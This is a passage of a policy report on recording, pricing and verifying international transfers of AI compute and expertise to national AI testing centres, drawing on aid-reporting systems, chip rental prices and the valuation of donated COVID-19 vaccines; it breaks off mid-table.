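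The earlier example was a $100 million loan for five years at 6 per cent, with yearly interest and the principal due at the end. The five interest payments of $6 million have a present value of $23.3 million, and the final $100 million has a present value of $65.0 million. The total is $88.3 million, so the grant element is 11.7 per cent. The loan fails the test and adds nothing to ODA. It would also fail for better-off developing countries, where the thresholds are lower, at 15 and 10 per cent, but so are the discount rates. If it had passed, the donor could have counted only the grant element of each amount it paid out.

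The Abu Dhabi Exports Office's loans to foreign buyers of Emirati goods and services resemble the DAC's export credits. If the United Arab Emirates reported them as export credits, outsiders would still not see the individual contracts, because the OECD publishes export credits only in broad totals, such as one donor's credits to a whole region. A reader might learn how much the Emirates lent to Africa but not which government borrowed or what it bought.

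### Where a company's gift of credits goes

A gift of cloud credits that a company pays for itself cannot be ODA, because the DAC classifies every grant as official or private according to who provides the funds. It can count as a private charitable flow if the company's motive is not primarily commercial. A cloud provider that also hopes to win a customer would have to decide which motive is stronger. If the commercial motive is stronger, the credits probably don't enter the statistics, since private flows at market terms consist of investments and loans that last more than a year.

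Staff time is even less likely to be counted. The DAC's rules on technical help with investment projects exclude help that companies provide at their own expense. If a company sends two engineers to set up a donated computing cluster and pays them itself, their work does not count as a separate contribution.

A gift recorded as private charity is hard to find afterwards. Anyone can read ODA records activity by activity, but the OECD keeps individual private flows confidential and releases only aggregates. In its summary table, the line for private grants covers "NGOs and civil society", so a company's gift has no line of its own. If a government instead bought the same compute credits and gave them to the testing centre as aid, public records would show the date, recipient and price.

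### Finding AI among the codes

Anyone totalling the support for AI safety must first find the relevant entries. Donors assign each activity up to ten purpose codes, with a percentage for each, and should use the most specific codes listed in an annex to the directives. They choose codes by the part of the recipient's economy or society that the activity is meant to strengthen, not by the type of goods provided. A tuberculosis clinic goes under tuberculosis control, and by the same reasoning, so would a test of software that detects tuberculosis on X-rays. Even a code reserved for AI would therefore miss projects that donors had filed under health or farming.

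The DAC also has eleven policy markers, with which donors flag aims such as gender equality, nutrition or adaptation to climate change, but none concerns AI. Donors can write their own keywords, so a government could add "AI safety" to its entries without asking the committee. But keywords are voluntary, and one donor may write "AI safety" while another writes "model evaluation" and a third leaves the field blank. Hashtags avoid this problem because members agree on their definitions and the OECD matches different spellings and translations before it publishes the data.

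### TOSSD

Total Official Support for Sustainable Development (TOSSD) is a newer framework with a wider scope than ODA. Its reporting instructions (TOSSD, 2023) invite data from traditional donors, developing countries that support others, and international organisations. Recipients can choose to add their own data, which gives a verifier a second account of the same transfer to compare with the provider's.

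Providers report each activity in the currency of the transaction, and TOSSD converts the amounts into dollars. It counts support in kind as well as grants, and has a separate method for measuring technical co-operation. It defines commitments and disbursements as the DAC system does. TOSSD's main figure adds up gross disbursements whether or not the terms are generous, so it does not measure the size of a gift. The $100 million loan that adds nothing to ODA would add $100 million to TOSSD once the lender has paid it out, if it supports sustainable development.

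TOSSD is more open than the DAC system about commercial lending by governments. It publishes every activity individually, after providers have removed confidential details such as company names. If the United Arab Emirates reported its export loans to TOSSD, an outsider could probably see each loan.

TOSSD records private companies' money only if an official action brought it in and someone can demonstrate the direct causal link. Public corporations, which it defines mainly as those in which the government controls more than half of the votes, count as official providers. If a state-owned cloud company and a private competitor each gave a testing centre the same number of accelerator-hours, only the state-owned company's gift would qualify without further proof.

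The framework has two pillars. The first covers resources that cross a border to a particular recipient. The second covers spending on regional and global needs, including international public goods, which anyone in at least two countries can use. An evaluation tool that a government pays for and releases as open-source software appears to be an international public good, so its release could be recorded once under the second pillar.

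TOSSD requires its data to follow the UN's principles for official statistics, which call for sound methods and impartiality. Following these principles does not mean that anyone has inspected each transfer.

### The UN framework for South-South cooperation

Developing countries call the support they give one another South-South cooperation and regard it as a partnership rather than aid from a donor to a recipient. A group of them chaired by India drew up a voluntary framework for measuring it, which the UN Statistical Commission welcomed in March 2022. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) helps countries apply the framework and gives the details in its *Manual for the framework to measure South–South cooperation* (2025), a version for pilot testing that experts from Brazil, Colombia and Mexico helped write.

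The provider's government reports, and it includes only official support to other developing countries on better than commercial terms, for development or humanitarian purposes. Trade and private philanthropy are outside the framework, so a company's gift of credits does not count. Governments sort the support into three groups:

- Group A is financial support, such as grants, cheap or interest-free loans, and contributions to development banks.
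- Group B is non-financial support that the provider expresses in money. It includes equipment, scholarships, training, technical cooperation and joint research.
- Group C contains the same kinds of support as group B, but the provider counts them in other units.

A government can report an activity in group B, group C or both. If it uses both, the two entries describe the same support. The units in group C are hours, individuals, items, square metres and tonnes. These work for donated servers, which are items of equipment, but not for cloud computing. The hours are hours worked by people, so entering accelerator-hours would be misleading. A government that opened a cloud account for a foreign ministry could perhaps count it as one "technical cooperation action", whether the account held a thousand accelerator-hours or a million. For experts, the unit is the number of people sent, whether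 they stay for a week or a year.

The form has 17 main fields, including a description of up to 500 characters and a link to a web page with more information. Governments may report only what they provided during the year in question, not support scheduled for later or totals accumulated over several years, so they cannot increase their figures by counting an old pledge again.

The provider's own government does most of the checking. One agency collects the data and compares them with earlier reports and, where it can, with the finance ministry's spending records. If something looks wrong, UNCTAD recommends phoning whoever submitted the data. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but the government that checks the figures also gets credit for the support.

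### First results

In April 2025, four countries had reported preliminary data and eleven were testing the framework, according to UNCTAD's *Bringing South-South cooperation into focus*. A year later, nine pilot countries in Latin America and the Caribbean had submitted data. Brazil reported the largest single-year amount, $159 million in 2022, followed by Mexico with $43 million, according to UNCTAD's *Measuring South–South Cooperation is critical to achieving sustainable development*. On average, 84 per cent of the support that countries had valued in money stayed within the region.

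Of the activities, 99 per cent were non-financial. Around 11 per cent had no monetary value, including everything Argentina and Uruguay reported, so a ranking by dollars would show both countries as giving nothing.

These are percentages of activities, so they do not show that 99 per cent of the effort or benefit came from non-financial support. Nine countries from one region also cannot represent the developing world, and the published results do not identify any support for AI.

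### The argument over putting a price on solidarity

UNCTAD's manual warns that money values alone would overlook much of what developing countries do for one another. Some governments prefer to report the scholarships they awarded or the experts they sent. There is also a political reason not to rely on prices, which can make a partner's help look like a small version of a rich donor's aid. Participants in an expert meeting, whose conclusions UNCTAD published, praised the framework as a way for Southern countries to account for their "mutual solidarity". Prices also reflect wages, so the same week of work is worth fewer dollars when it comes from a country with low salaries.

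The case for prices is mainly practical. A finance ministry needs a cost to decide whether to repeat a programme, and taxpayers need one to see what their government gave away. Experts at the same meeting considered measurement important for public accountability. Money is also the only common unit in which a secondment and a server can be added together. The framework supplies data for a UN indicator of "additional financial resources" for developing countries, and a count of experts does not fit easily into such a total.

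Reports of AI transfers should put the physical quantity first and the price second. A reader can later value 1,000 hours on a named chip at whatever price seems fair, but cannot convert $3,000 in credits back into hours without the provider's price list from that date. Governments can already report most non-financial support as both a quantity and a monetary value by using groups B and C together. To do the same for compute, they would need accelerator-hours as an additional unit.

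### IATI and the Hiroshima Process

IATI is a voluntary standard that aid agencies, charities and companies can use to publish their own activities and transactions online in a common format. They remain responsible for the accuracy of their data. Transactions are sums of money, but publishers can add results in other units, such as the number of people trained. IATI is the only one of the four systems in which a cloud company could publish its gift under its own name without going through a government.

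At a meeting hosted by IATI (2025), TOSSD's representatives said that IATI offered real-time data and more detail on activities' progress, which would help a verifier who otherwise has to wait for annual statistics. As of May 2024, IATI held data on more than 1,200 activities and 40,000 transactions involving South-South cooperation or three-way projects with another partner. TOSSD reported that 17 providers had declared $9.3 billion of South-South support in 2023. An IATI working group was still looking for clearer ways to label South-South activities, and AI safety support would need a reliable label too.

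AI developers also have their own reporting framework, which the OECD hosts under the G7's Hiroshima Process. They use it to describe how they manage the risks of their AI systems. If a developer mentions help to another country in its answers, a verifier can follow this up, but the mention is a usable record only if it gives the recipient, the quantity and the dates.

### One transfer in four systems

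Suppose that in 2027 a private company in Country P gives the national AI testing centre of Country R credits for 200,000 accelerator-hours, with a list price of $500,000. The centre uses 80,000 of these hours by the end of the year. P's government also seconds two evaluators from its safety institute for six months, a total of 240 working days, at a cost of $150,000. Assume that P is a DAC member for the Creditor Reporting System and a developing country for the UN framework, and that R qualifies as a recipient throughout.

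| System | The two evaluators | The company's credits | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creditor Reporting System | ODA of $150,000 | At most a private grant within a published total | A visible record of the credits; separate fields for accelerator-hours, working days and use |
| TOSSD | Official support, reported with P's other technical co-operation | Excluded, unless an official action brought them about | The credits |
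| UN South-South framework | Two experts in group C, their cost in group B, or both | Excluded as private | The credits; the length of the secondment, unless P describes it |
| IATI | An activity that P's government can publish | An activity that the company can publish | Either half, if its provider does not publish; the connection between them, unless one refers to the other |

The company would probably announce $500,000, while P's official statistics would show $150,000 or just two experts. Neither would show that the centre left 120,000 hours unused.

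If P's government instead buys the credits from the company and donates them, the purchase qualifies as official support in the first three systems. Reported international support could therefore rise even though the centre receives no extra accelerator-hours.

### A minimum record

A provider can avoid most of these losses by keeping one full record of twelve fields and filling in each system's form from it. The example covers the company's half of the transfer, and the last column shows where similar information goes in the existing systems.

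| Field | Example | Closest existing fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record number | C-2027-001 | Identification number (CRS); project number (UN) |
| 2. Provider and source of funds | Company C in Country P; its own funds | Extending agency (CRS); provider agency (UN) |
| 3. Recipient | National AI testing centre, Country R | Recipient |
| 4. Implementer and other partners | None | Channel of delivery (CRS, TOSSD); additional partners (UN) |
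| 5. Title and description | Cloud compute for AI safety evaluations | Title and description (CRS, UN) |
| 6. Kind of support | Compute | Modality |
| 7. Purpose | AI safety, with the sector code and development goal | Purpose code and keywords (CRS); sector and goal (TOSSD, UN) |
| 8. Terms | Free; tied to Company C's cloud | Type of finance and tying (CRS); financial instrument (TOSSD) |
| 9. Dates | Agreed 1 February; opened 1 March; expires 31 December 2027 | Commitment, start and completion dates (CRS); reporting year (UN) |
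| 10. Quantity at each stage | 200,000 H100 hours committed and delivered; 80,000 used | Quantity (UN), but only in its own units |
| 11. Money value and its basis | $500,000 at list price | Commitments and disbursements (CRS, TOSSD); amount disbursed (UN) |
| 12. Evidence and related records | Usage log signed by both sides; see G-2027-001 | External link (UN) |

Each payer should have its own record, because the DAC and TOSSD treat public and private money differently. The government's record for the evaluators would be numbered G-2027-001, and a reader could use the two record numbers to see that both gifts went to the same centre. For a multi-year transfer, the provider should record each calendar year's quantity and value separately, since governments report annually.

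Fields 10 and 12 are the hardest to fit into the existing forms, but a provider can put their main contents in the description. For example, this text is well within the UN framework's 500-character limit: "AI safety. 200,000 accelerator-hours (Nvidia H100) for the national AI testing centre of Country R; 80,000 used by 31 December 2027. Value at list price. Usage log signed by provider and recipient. Related record: G-2027-001."

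## Putting a quantity and a price on compute

The minimum record has separate fields for the quantity of a transfer and its value in money. Suppose a provider gives a national testing centre the use of 100 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. That is 216,000 accelerator-hours (100 × 90 × 24), which could be valued at anywhere from about $20,000 to $2.4 million at 2026 prices, depending on which price the provider chooses. Measurements in physical units vary less, but each unit leaves out something a verifier needs to know.

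### Accelerator-hours, reference chips, FLOP and tokens

Accelerator-hours are the easiest unit to compare with a log, but they do not show how many chips the centre has at one time. A single chip running for almost 25 years also yields 216,000 hours. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the centre would need at least three linked chips to load it. The record should therefore give the number of chips available together as well as the total hours.

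A donor that gives several types of chip may convert them all into hours on one reference chip, but the total depends on the conversion rate. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so by that measure 1,000 H200 hours equal 1,000 H100 hours. The H200 also has more and faster memory, and it rents for more. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a report on a Korean news site, gave hourly rents on 7 September of $3.28 for an H100 and $4.56 for an H200. At those rents, 1,000 H200 hours equal 1,390 H100 hours.

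Conversion rates based on rent also change quickly. H200 rents rose by 160 per cent in 2026 and H100 rents by 35 per cent, according to figures from the investment firm a16z in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. At those rents, an H200 hour was worth almost twice as many H100 hours as in January, although neither chip had changed. A provider can still publish a converted total, but it should also give the original hours by chip type and the conversion rate.

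FLOP measure arithmetic instead of time. An H100 can carry out roughly 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI work. At that peak speed, 216,000 hours would yield 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Real programs run more slowly because chips have to wait for data from memory or from one another. If the centre's programs achieve 40 per cent of the peak, the calculation is:

100 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

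That is about as much arithmetic as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, its 2020 language model. The figure assumes that the chips are busy for all 90 days. The 40 per cent describes how fast they work while busy, not the share of hours they are in use. Providers can inflate a FLOP figure by basing it on 8-bit numbers, which roughly double the H100's peak speed. Few outsiders can observe the speed a program achieved, so FLOP are better for estimating what a gift could accomplish than for recording what the recipient received.

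Some providers give access to a finished model instead of chips, and measure that access in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A token count does not show the size of the model. The compute needed is commonly approximated as two operations per parameter for each token, so 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP would cover about 1.6 trillion tokens from a model with 100 billion parameters, or 16 trillion from one with 10 billion. Many models also split text in less common languages into more tokens than the same text in English, so a centre that tests in Yoruba may use up a token grant sooner. A pledge in tokens should specify the model and version, and how many tokens the recipient may send and receive, with separate figures because providers often charge different prices for each.

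### Compute given and compute in a country

A transfer is a flow, the amount a recipient gets over a period, while the compute installed in a country is a stock. Governments that treat changes in the stock as evidence of support can be misled, because either can change without the other. If the testing centre uses chips in a data centre abroad, it receives 216,000 hours and the stock in its country stays the same. If a cloud company opens a commercial data centre nearby, the stock rises although nobody has received a gift.

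The OECD has the most systematic international count of the stock of AI compute. It began by counting cloud regions, the areas in which cloud companies group their data centres. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports that a 2023 pilot found 187 regions of six major providers in 39 economies. Thirteen OECD countries hosted public cloud hardware suitable for training advanced models, and four more hosted hardware suitable only for running them. The other members had no public cloud compute for AI.

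The OECD has since moved to a smaller unit, the availability zone, which contains one or more data centres within a region. Its software queries each provider's public interface to find which types of chip a customer can rent in each zone. The OECD then sorts chips into four tiers, from those that can train models to those unsuitable for AI, and gives each zone the tier of its best chip.

This method is cheap and repeatable, but it cannot show how many chips a zone contains, because providers do not disclose that. A zone with one H100 therefore gets the same entry as a zone with 10,000. The top tier is also broad, including both the A100 of 2020 and the much newer B300. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, charged $1.475 an hour for an A100 and $14.04 for a B300 in US regions, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. Those prices predate an update due in October 2026. The OECD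 also counts only public clouds, so servers that a donor shipped to a university would not appear.

The OECD's data are still useful for planning a transfer, because they can show whether a recipient could use public cloud chips under its own country's laws or would have to send its test data abroad. For example, the AWS price list for reserved H100s includes no location in Africa, so an African centre with a grant of those hours would use chips on another continent.

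### Four ways to price an hour

A list price is the price a cloud company advertises, before any discount. In April 2026 AWS listed a machine with eight H100s at $55.04 an hour, or $6.88 per chip, according to *AWS p5.48xlarge Price* by Holori, a company that tracks cloud prices. Holori's *a3-highgpu-8g* puts Google's equivalent at $88.49 in January, or $11.06 per chip. These prices are public, which helps a verifier, but large customers rarely need to pay them. AWS offered 37 per cent off to customers who committed to one type of machine for a year.

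Negotiated prices are lower still. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers, explains in *The Great GPU Shortage* that most rentals are contracts of at least six months at privately negotiated prices. In March 2026 a one-year H100 contract cost about $2.35 an hour. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave $2.74 for completed rentals from neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. Advertised rates had a provisional median of $3.53. These last two figures come from different samples and periods, so the gap between them does not measure the usual discount.

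Marginal cost is what the provider spends, or gives up, because of the gift. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, this is mostly electricity. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling might use one kilowatt, which would cost $0.10 an hour at an assumed $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. If a paying customer would have rented the chips, the provider also gives up the rent. SemiAnalysis found rental capacity sold out for every type of AI chip in early 2026. A provider that donated hours then was probably giving up close to the full market price, which is much more than the cost of the electricity.

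The fourth basis is what the recipient would otherwise have paid. It might have rented from a cheaper company, used fewer or older chips, or gone without. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, found H100s from $1.49 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai. A centre that would have rented at that price has saved $1.49 for every hour it needed, whatever the provider's price. If it would have rented nothing, it has saved no money, though the gift may have let it run tests that it otherwise could not have.

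The table applies these prices to the 216,000 hours.

| Price basis | Price per hour | Value of the gift | What it measures | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price, Google | $11.06 | $2,389,230 | The bill for a customer with no discount | The provider |
| List price, AWS | $6.88 | $1,486,080 | The same, at another company | The provider |
| Completed neocloud rentals | $2.74 | $591,840 | What customers were paying | Neither side, if the service is comparable |
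| Recipient's cheapest alternative | $1.49 | $321,840 | The recipient's saving, if it would have rented there | Whoever describes the alternative |
| Electricity for idle chips (assumed) | $0.10 | $21,600 | The provider's extra cost | Critics who want the gift to look small |

The choice of price matters most when a provider has pledged a dollar amount. A company that pledged $10 million in support could meet its pledge with about 904,000 hours at Google's list price. At the price of completed rentals, it would owe about 3.6 million hours, four times as many.

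The completed-rental price is the best default for comparing gifts, because it reflects what compute hours sell for and does not depend on the provider's own price list. Large cloud companies will object that they offer better security, support and reliability than a neocloud. They may be right, and a provider can show this by stating what its own customers pay for a similar amount of compute over a similar period. The provider's marginal cost is more relevant for judging generosity, and the cost of the recipient's alternative is more relevant for estimating how much money the gift freed for other purposes.

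### How donors priced surplus vaccines

Aid statisticians faced a similar problem in 2021. Wealthy countries had ordered more COVID-19 vaccine than they needed and began giving the surplus to developing countries. DAC members had to decide whether these doses counted as ODA and at what price.

Under the DAC's directives, donors were to value aid in kind at its market price at the time of the transfer or, if that was unknown, at what the government had paid for it. Neither price worked well for vaccines. Prices varied by manufacturer and buyer, with no clear market rate, and purchase contracts were confidential, so outsiders could not check what governments had paid.

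In OECD's *Valuation of donations of excess COVID-19 vaccine doses to developing countries* (2021), the committee's Secretariat proposed a single price of $6.72 a dose. This was the quantity-weighted average price of donated doses that had reached lower-income countries through COVAX, a vaccine-sharing scheme. The Secretariat argued that a single price was simple and that outsiders could verify it. It was also what COVAX would pay for a dose with a donor's cash, so donors would get the same credit for money as for vaccines. If governments got too little credit for donated doses, they might sell their surplus instead.

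The price came with safeguards. Donors could count doses only after the recipient country had received them. Expired doses did not count, and the rest needed at least ten weeks of shelf life on arrival unless the recipient accepted less. Donors were to compare the total with what they had spent and adjust it if necessary. They were also asked to describe the type and number of doses and to report shipping and syringes separately.

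Members had until 21 December 2021 to object, and one did, so the price became guidance instead of a binding rule. Ritchie's *Counting excess vaccine donations as ODA inflated aid in 2021* identified the objector as Hungary, which had bought the more expensive Sinopharm vaccine and wanted to use its own purchase price. A few other members opposed counting surplus doses at all.

When Ritchie examined the full data, he found a wide range of prices:

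| Average value per surplus dose, 2021 | Donors |
|---|---|
| $0 | Australia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, United States |
| $3.97 to $6.26 | Czechia, Austria, Belgium, Sweden, Spain, Slovakia |
| $6.72 | Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Japan, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia |
| $10.59 | Hungary |
| Not enough information | Ireland, New Zealand, Poland, South Korea, United Kingdom |

Before donors had reported their donations, the Center for Global Development's *The Vaccine Mark-Up* estimated that the United Kingdom had paid about $4.40 for each dose it planned to donate. Counting each dose at $6.72 would put an extra $2.32 towards the country's fixed aid target and let the government cut other aid by the same amount, or $232 million for 100 million doses. Charities objected more fundamentally that governments had bought the doses for their own citizens and, by buying too many during a shortage,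 had helped to deprive poorer countries of vaccines.

Haje Schütte, who headed the OECD's work on development finance, replied publicly that $6.72 would often be less than donors had paid, and that those who had given mostly cheap vaccines would lower their figures. The OECD's *Valuation of donations of excess COVID-19 vaccine doses to developing countries* (2022) reported that the guidance had "successfully prevented ODA inflation". Surplus doses made up $2.3 billion, or 1.3 per cent, of preliminary aid for 2021. Every member that reported surplus doses followed the guidance except Hungary, which claimed $36 million instead of the $22.9 million the common price would have produced.

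The evidence mostly supports the OECD on the narrower charge that donors counted more than they had paid. Ritchie estimated that the United Kingdom recorded about $4.50 a dose, close to its cost. But Japan gave only AstraZeneca vaccine and counted it at $6.72 a dose, while Czechia, Belgium and Hungary recorded about $2.10 for the same vaccine. Either Japan had paid more than three times as much or it had not made the adjustment. Outsiders could not check the price in the aid data for the five countries that left out the type and number of doses.

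The charities objected to any price because they thought the correct value was zero. In 2022 the Secretariat let members choose whether to stop counting donated doses or keep counting them at an updated price. According to Ritchie, the members apparently chose to keep counting them, at $6.66.

### Idle chips and surplus doses

A company with idle chips is in some ways like a government with surplus vaccine. Each bought the supply for its own purposes, and giving away what it cannot use costs it little. The company would also rather keep its contract prices secret, which a common reference price allows. If a provider has a dollar target, overvaluing the surplus reduces how much else it must give.

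Compute, like vaccines, can be hoarded. SemiAnalysis reported that customers who had secured chips in early 2026 would not release them, despite rising prices. A company that reserves too much capacity during a shortage and later donates the surplus may have helped create the need that its donation meets.

The main difference is that compute can't be stored. A surplus dose keeps until its expiry date, but an unused hour of compute is lost. The provider also keeps the chip and can sell the next hour to someone else. It can therefore offer a recipient only the times when demand is low, or reserve the right to interrupt the recipient's work. Interruptible hours are worth less than guaranteed ones, so the record should show which kind the recipient received.

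An hour on a named chip is also easier to price than a vaccine dose was in 2021. Rental markets publish prices for the H100. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* reports that the exchange operator CME Group planned to launch contracts tied to H100 and B200 rental prices on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review. Such contracts would give verifiers a public reference price that no donor controls.

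Most of the vaccine safeguards would work for compute. A provider would count hours only once the recipient could use them, value them at no more than its own customers pay, and list the type and number of chips. Setup help from an engineer would go on a separate line, as syringes did, and needs its own valuation method. A government that buys cloud time specifically for a foreign centre can report what it paid, as donors could for vaccines they bought for developing countries.

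### Changing prices and expiring credits

The rent for a chip can rise even after newer chips appear. The average market price of an H100 in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, but then demand rose faster than supply. One-year contracts went from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 the following March, and 정 reported a rise from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026. Over that month, the value of the 216,000 hours would have risen from $581,040 to $708,480.

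The record also has to name the price index, because indexes differ. The completed-rental price in EconoTimes works out to about $2.62 for mid-September, only roughly ten days after 정's $3.28.

For a grant that lasts several years, the aid-in-kind rule implies valuing each year's hours at that year's price. Suppose that in late 2023 a provider had promised 216,000 hours a year for three years and announced their value as $4.29 million, using the price at the time of $6.62 an hour. If the centre had received the three portions in late 2023, the third quarter of 2024 and September 2025, they would have been worth $3.02 million at the SemiAnalysis prices for those periods ($6.62, $4.44 and $2.90). The announced value would have been 42 per cent too high, even though the provider delivered every hour it promised.

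A credit in dollars leaves the recipient with the risk of a price rise. In March 2025 AWS charged $3.93 per H100 hour for capacity reserved in advance in Ohio, so $100,000 bought about 25,400 hours. By 11 October 2026 the rate was $5.97, according to IntuitionLabs, and the same credit bought about 16,750 hours. AWS charges the rate on the day of purchase even if the reservation starts later, so a centre that expects prices to rise can avoid the increase by booking early. A pledge in hours puts this risk on the provider, which knows the market better and can bear it more easily.

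Credits can also expire before the recipient is ready to use them. As with the ten-week rule for vaccines, a credit could count as delivered only if enough time remains for the planned work. Ten weeks would be too short for a centre that still has to hire staff, so the two parties should agree on the period in advance. When a credit expires, the provider should calculate the unspent amount from usage records, publish it and subtract it from the final value.

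A provider's accounts are unlikely to show what donated compute is worth. The provider records electricity, wages and chip depreciation as ordinary expenses whether or not a customer pays for the hours, so it need not list donated hours separately. Recipients' accounts can be more informative, because US accounting standards require charities to report gifts in kind separately and explain how they estimated fair value, which is roughly what the gift would fetch in a normal sale. A foreign government's testing centre does not have to follow those standards, but it could do the same.

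Digital gifts to UN bodies raise the same difficulty. In a table of funding methods, *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) puts digital contributions to UNICEF, the UN children's agency, at the equivalent of hundreds of millions a year "at low marginal cost". The paper also lists transparent valuation as a requirement. Without it, readers cannot tell whether such a total is based on what the providers spent, what UNICEF saved or list prices.

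### A quantity and value that others can check

After the quantity, the record should give the money value with its price basis, source and date. If the gift of 100 chips began on 16 October 2026, the entry could read:

*216,000 accelerator-hours: 100 linked Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB of memory, guaranteed from 16 October 2026 to 13 January 2027. Value: $591,840, at $2.74 an hour for completed neocloud rentals on 16 October 2026. Provider's list price: $6.88 an hour.*

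The provider can still quote $1.49 million, the value at its list price, but anyone who sees the full entry will know how it calculated that figure.

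## Checking that compute was delivered and used

The entry for 100 H100s over 90 days shows what the parties agreed and what the chips were worth. A verifier needs evidence that the recipient could start work on those chips to record the grant as delivered, and evidence that the recipient did work on them to record it as used. Who holds this evidence depends on whether the recipient gets credits on the provider's cloud, reserved time on a shared cluster (a group of linked machines), or hardware that the provider ships to the recipient's building.

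The table lists the evidence roughly from weakest to strongest, with the party that holds it.

| Evidence | Cloud credits | Time on a shared cluster | Shipped hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Provider | Provider or cluster operator | Provider |
| Account statement | Provider's billing system | Operator's list of allocations | Provider's invoice and shipping papers, with an import record at customs |
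| Usage or scheduler log | Provider | Operator | Recipient |
| Recipient's confirmation | Recipient's own list of jobs | Recipient's own list of jobs | Signed receipt with serial numbers |
| Independent sample of jobs | Reviewer, with help from provider and recipient | Reviewer, with help from operator and recipient | Reviewer, with help from recipient |
| Inspection on site | Adds little, because the machines serve many customers | Shows that the cluster exists, but not who used it | Reviewer counts the chips and switches them on |

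### Credits on a provider's cloud

In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the American cloud company Voltage Park announced a gift of one million H100 hours to the NAIRR pilot, a US programme that gives researchers access to AI computing. The announcement is better than most because it specifies the chip and the number of hours, equal to about 114 chips running for a year, but it is still only the provider's claim. The programme's own records offer a second source. The NAIRR Pilot (2025) tells applicants that it will publish each project's leader, title, abstract and allocated resources, so a verifier could add up the awards of Voltage Park's chips and compare the total with the million hours announced. The programme does not promise to publish the hours used.

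An account statement shows that the provider has posted the credits and how many the recipient has spent. But a centre can have a full balance and still be unable to run any chips, because cloud companies often limit how many AI chips a new account may run, and a location may have none free. The simplest remedy is for the centre to start all 100 chips together for an hour on the opening day and run a standard program whose speed on an H100 is already known. This test uses 100 accelerator-hours and would reveal both a low limit and an older chip.

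The provider's usage log records when each machine started and stopped. The provider bills paying customers from the same system, so it has good reason to keep the log accurate. However, it also charges for machines that are switched on but idle. If an evaluator forgets to switch off an eight-chip machine at nine on Friday evening, the machine will have used up 480 accelerator-hours by nine on Monday morning.

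A recipient's signature on the provider's statement adds little evidence if the recipient has only copied the figures. It adds much more if the recipient's staff keep their own list of jobs, with dates and projects, because different people then compile the two records and make different mistakes.

### Reserved time on a shared cluster

On a shared cluster, users submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that queues them and assigns chips as they become free. Its log normally records each job's user, project, number of chips, and start and end times. The operator holds this log, and if the operator is a university or public laboratory rather than the donor, it has less reason to overstate how much the donated compute was used.

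The log measures how long a job occupied the chips, which can be much longer than the time they spent working. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, records the type and number of GPUs that a user requested but not how heavily those GPUs were used, according to navify's *SLURM Usage Tracking & Reporting*. On one cluster at Boston University, researchers reserved 49,437 GPU-hours between July and September 2026, and the university counted 26,601 of them, or 54 per cent, as utilised (Boston University, 2026). Reservations covered 60 per cent of the cluster's capacity, so the utilised hours came to about a third of capacity.

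The utilisation rate also depends on which capacity figure operators divide by. NERSC's *Perlmutter Utilization* (2026) gives two averages for the same American supercomputer from January to May 2026. Use was 82.7 per cent of a fixed capacity of 1,792 nodes (the separate computers in a cluster), but 89.0 per cent of the capacity that staff recorded each day, about 1,664 nodes. Almost all of the difference comes from the choice of capacity figure.

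An allocation can change during a grant. NLR, a US national laboratory, automatically cuts allocations after each of the first three quarters if projects have used less than they planned (*Resource Allocation Reductions*). If an operator cut a grant of 216,000 hours to 160,000, a centre that used 129,600 would appear to have used 81 per cent of its allocation instead of 60. A verifier should ask for the original allocation and every later change.

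Scheduler logs are still useful evidence despite these problems. White, DeLeon and colleagues analysed 16 months of use across the advanced computing systems that American researchers share through the ACCESS programme, showing that one team can examine many operators' records together. But a verifier should report "hours occupied" unless the operator also measures how busy the chips were.

### Hardware shipped to the recipient

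When a provider ships servers, the recipient holds the most useful records of how they are used. The provider keeps the invoice and shipping papers, and customs has an import record that neither party wrote. After delivery, however, the recipient runs the scheduler and can edit its log.

A supplier can also have purchase records long before it has working machines. Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) reports that CtrlS Datacenters, one of the companies India's government had chosen to supply AI chips, had shared its purchase orders but had not confirmed installation or begun connecting its system to the government's portal. A purchase order shows that somebody agreed to buy chips, and installation shows that the chips arrived, but approved users can't reach them until the supplier connects its system to the portal.

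An inspector can confirm that the machines arrived by checking their serial numbers against the invoice, switching them on and running a short test. One visit cannot show that the machines were there the week before or will be there the week after. A second, unannounced visit, or a monthly test that reports the serial numbers, makes it harder to borrow machines for the inspection or sell them afterwards.

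Electricity bills are a rough check on whether the compute was used. At about one kilowatt for each H100, 129,600 GPU-hours of heavy use would take about 129,600 kilowatt-hours. If the bill showed only 30,000 kilowatt-hours, the recipient's log would be very hard to believe. A high bill is weaker evidence, because other equipment in the building could account for it.

### Reconciling a grant of 216,000 hours

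Suppose that a national testing centre received the 216,000 hours as reserved time on a shared cluster (all figures are invented). The scheduler log shows that the centre used 129,600 hours, or 60 per cent of the allocation, and left 86,400 unused. The reviewer compares the project code on each job with the centre's list of registered safety projects and can match 118,000 hours. The other 11,600 logged hours, or 9 per cent of the log, belong to no registered project.

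The two gaps need different checks.

| Gap | Possible explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|
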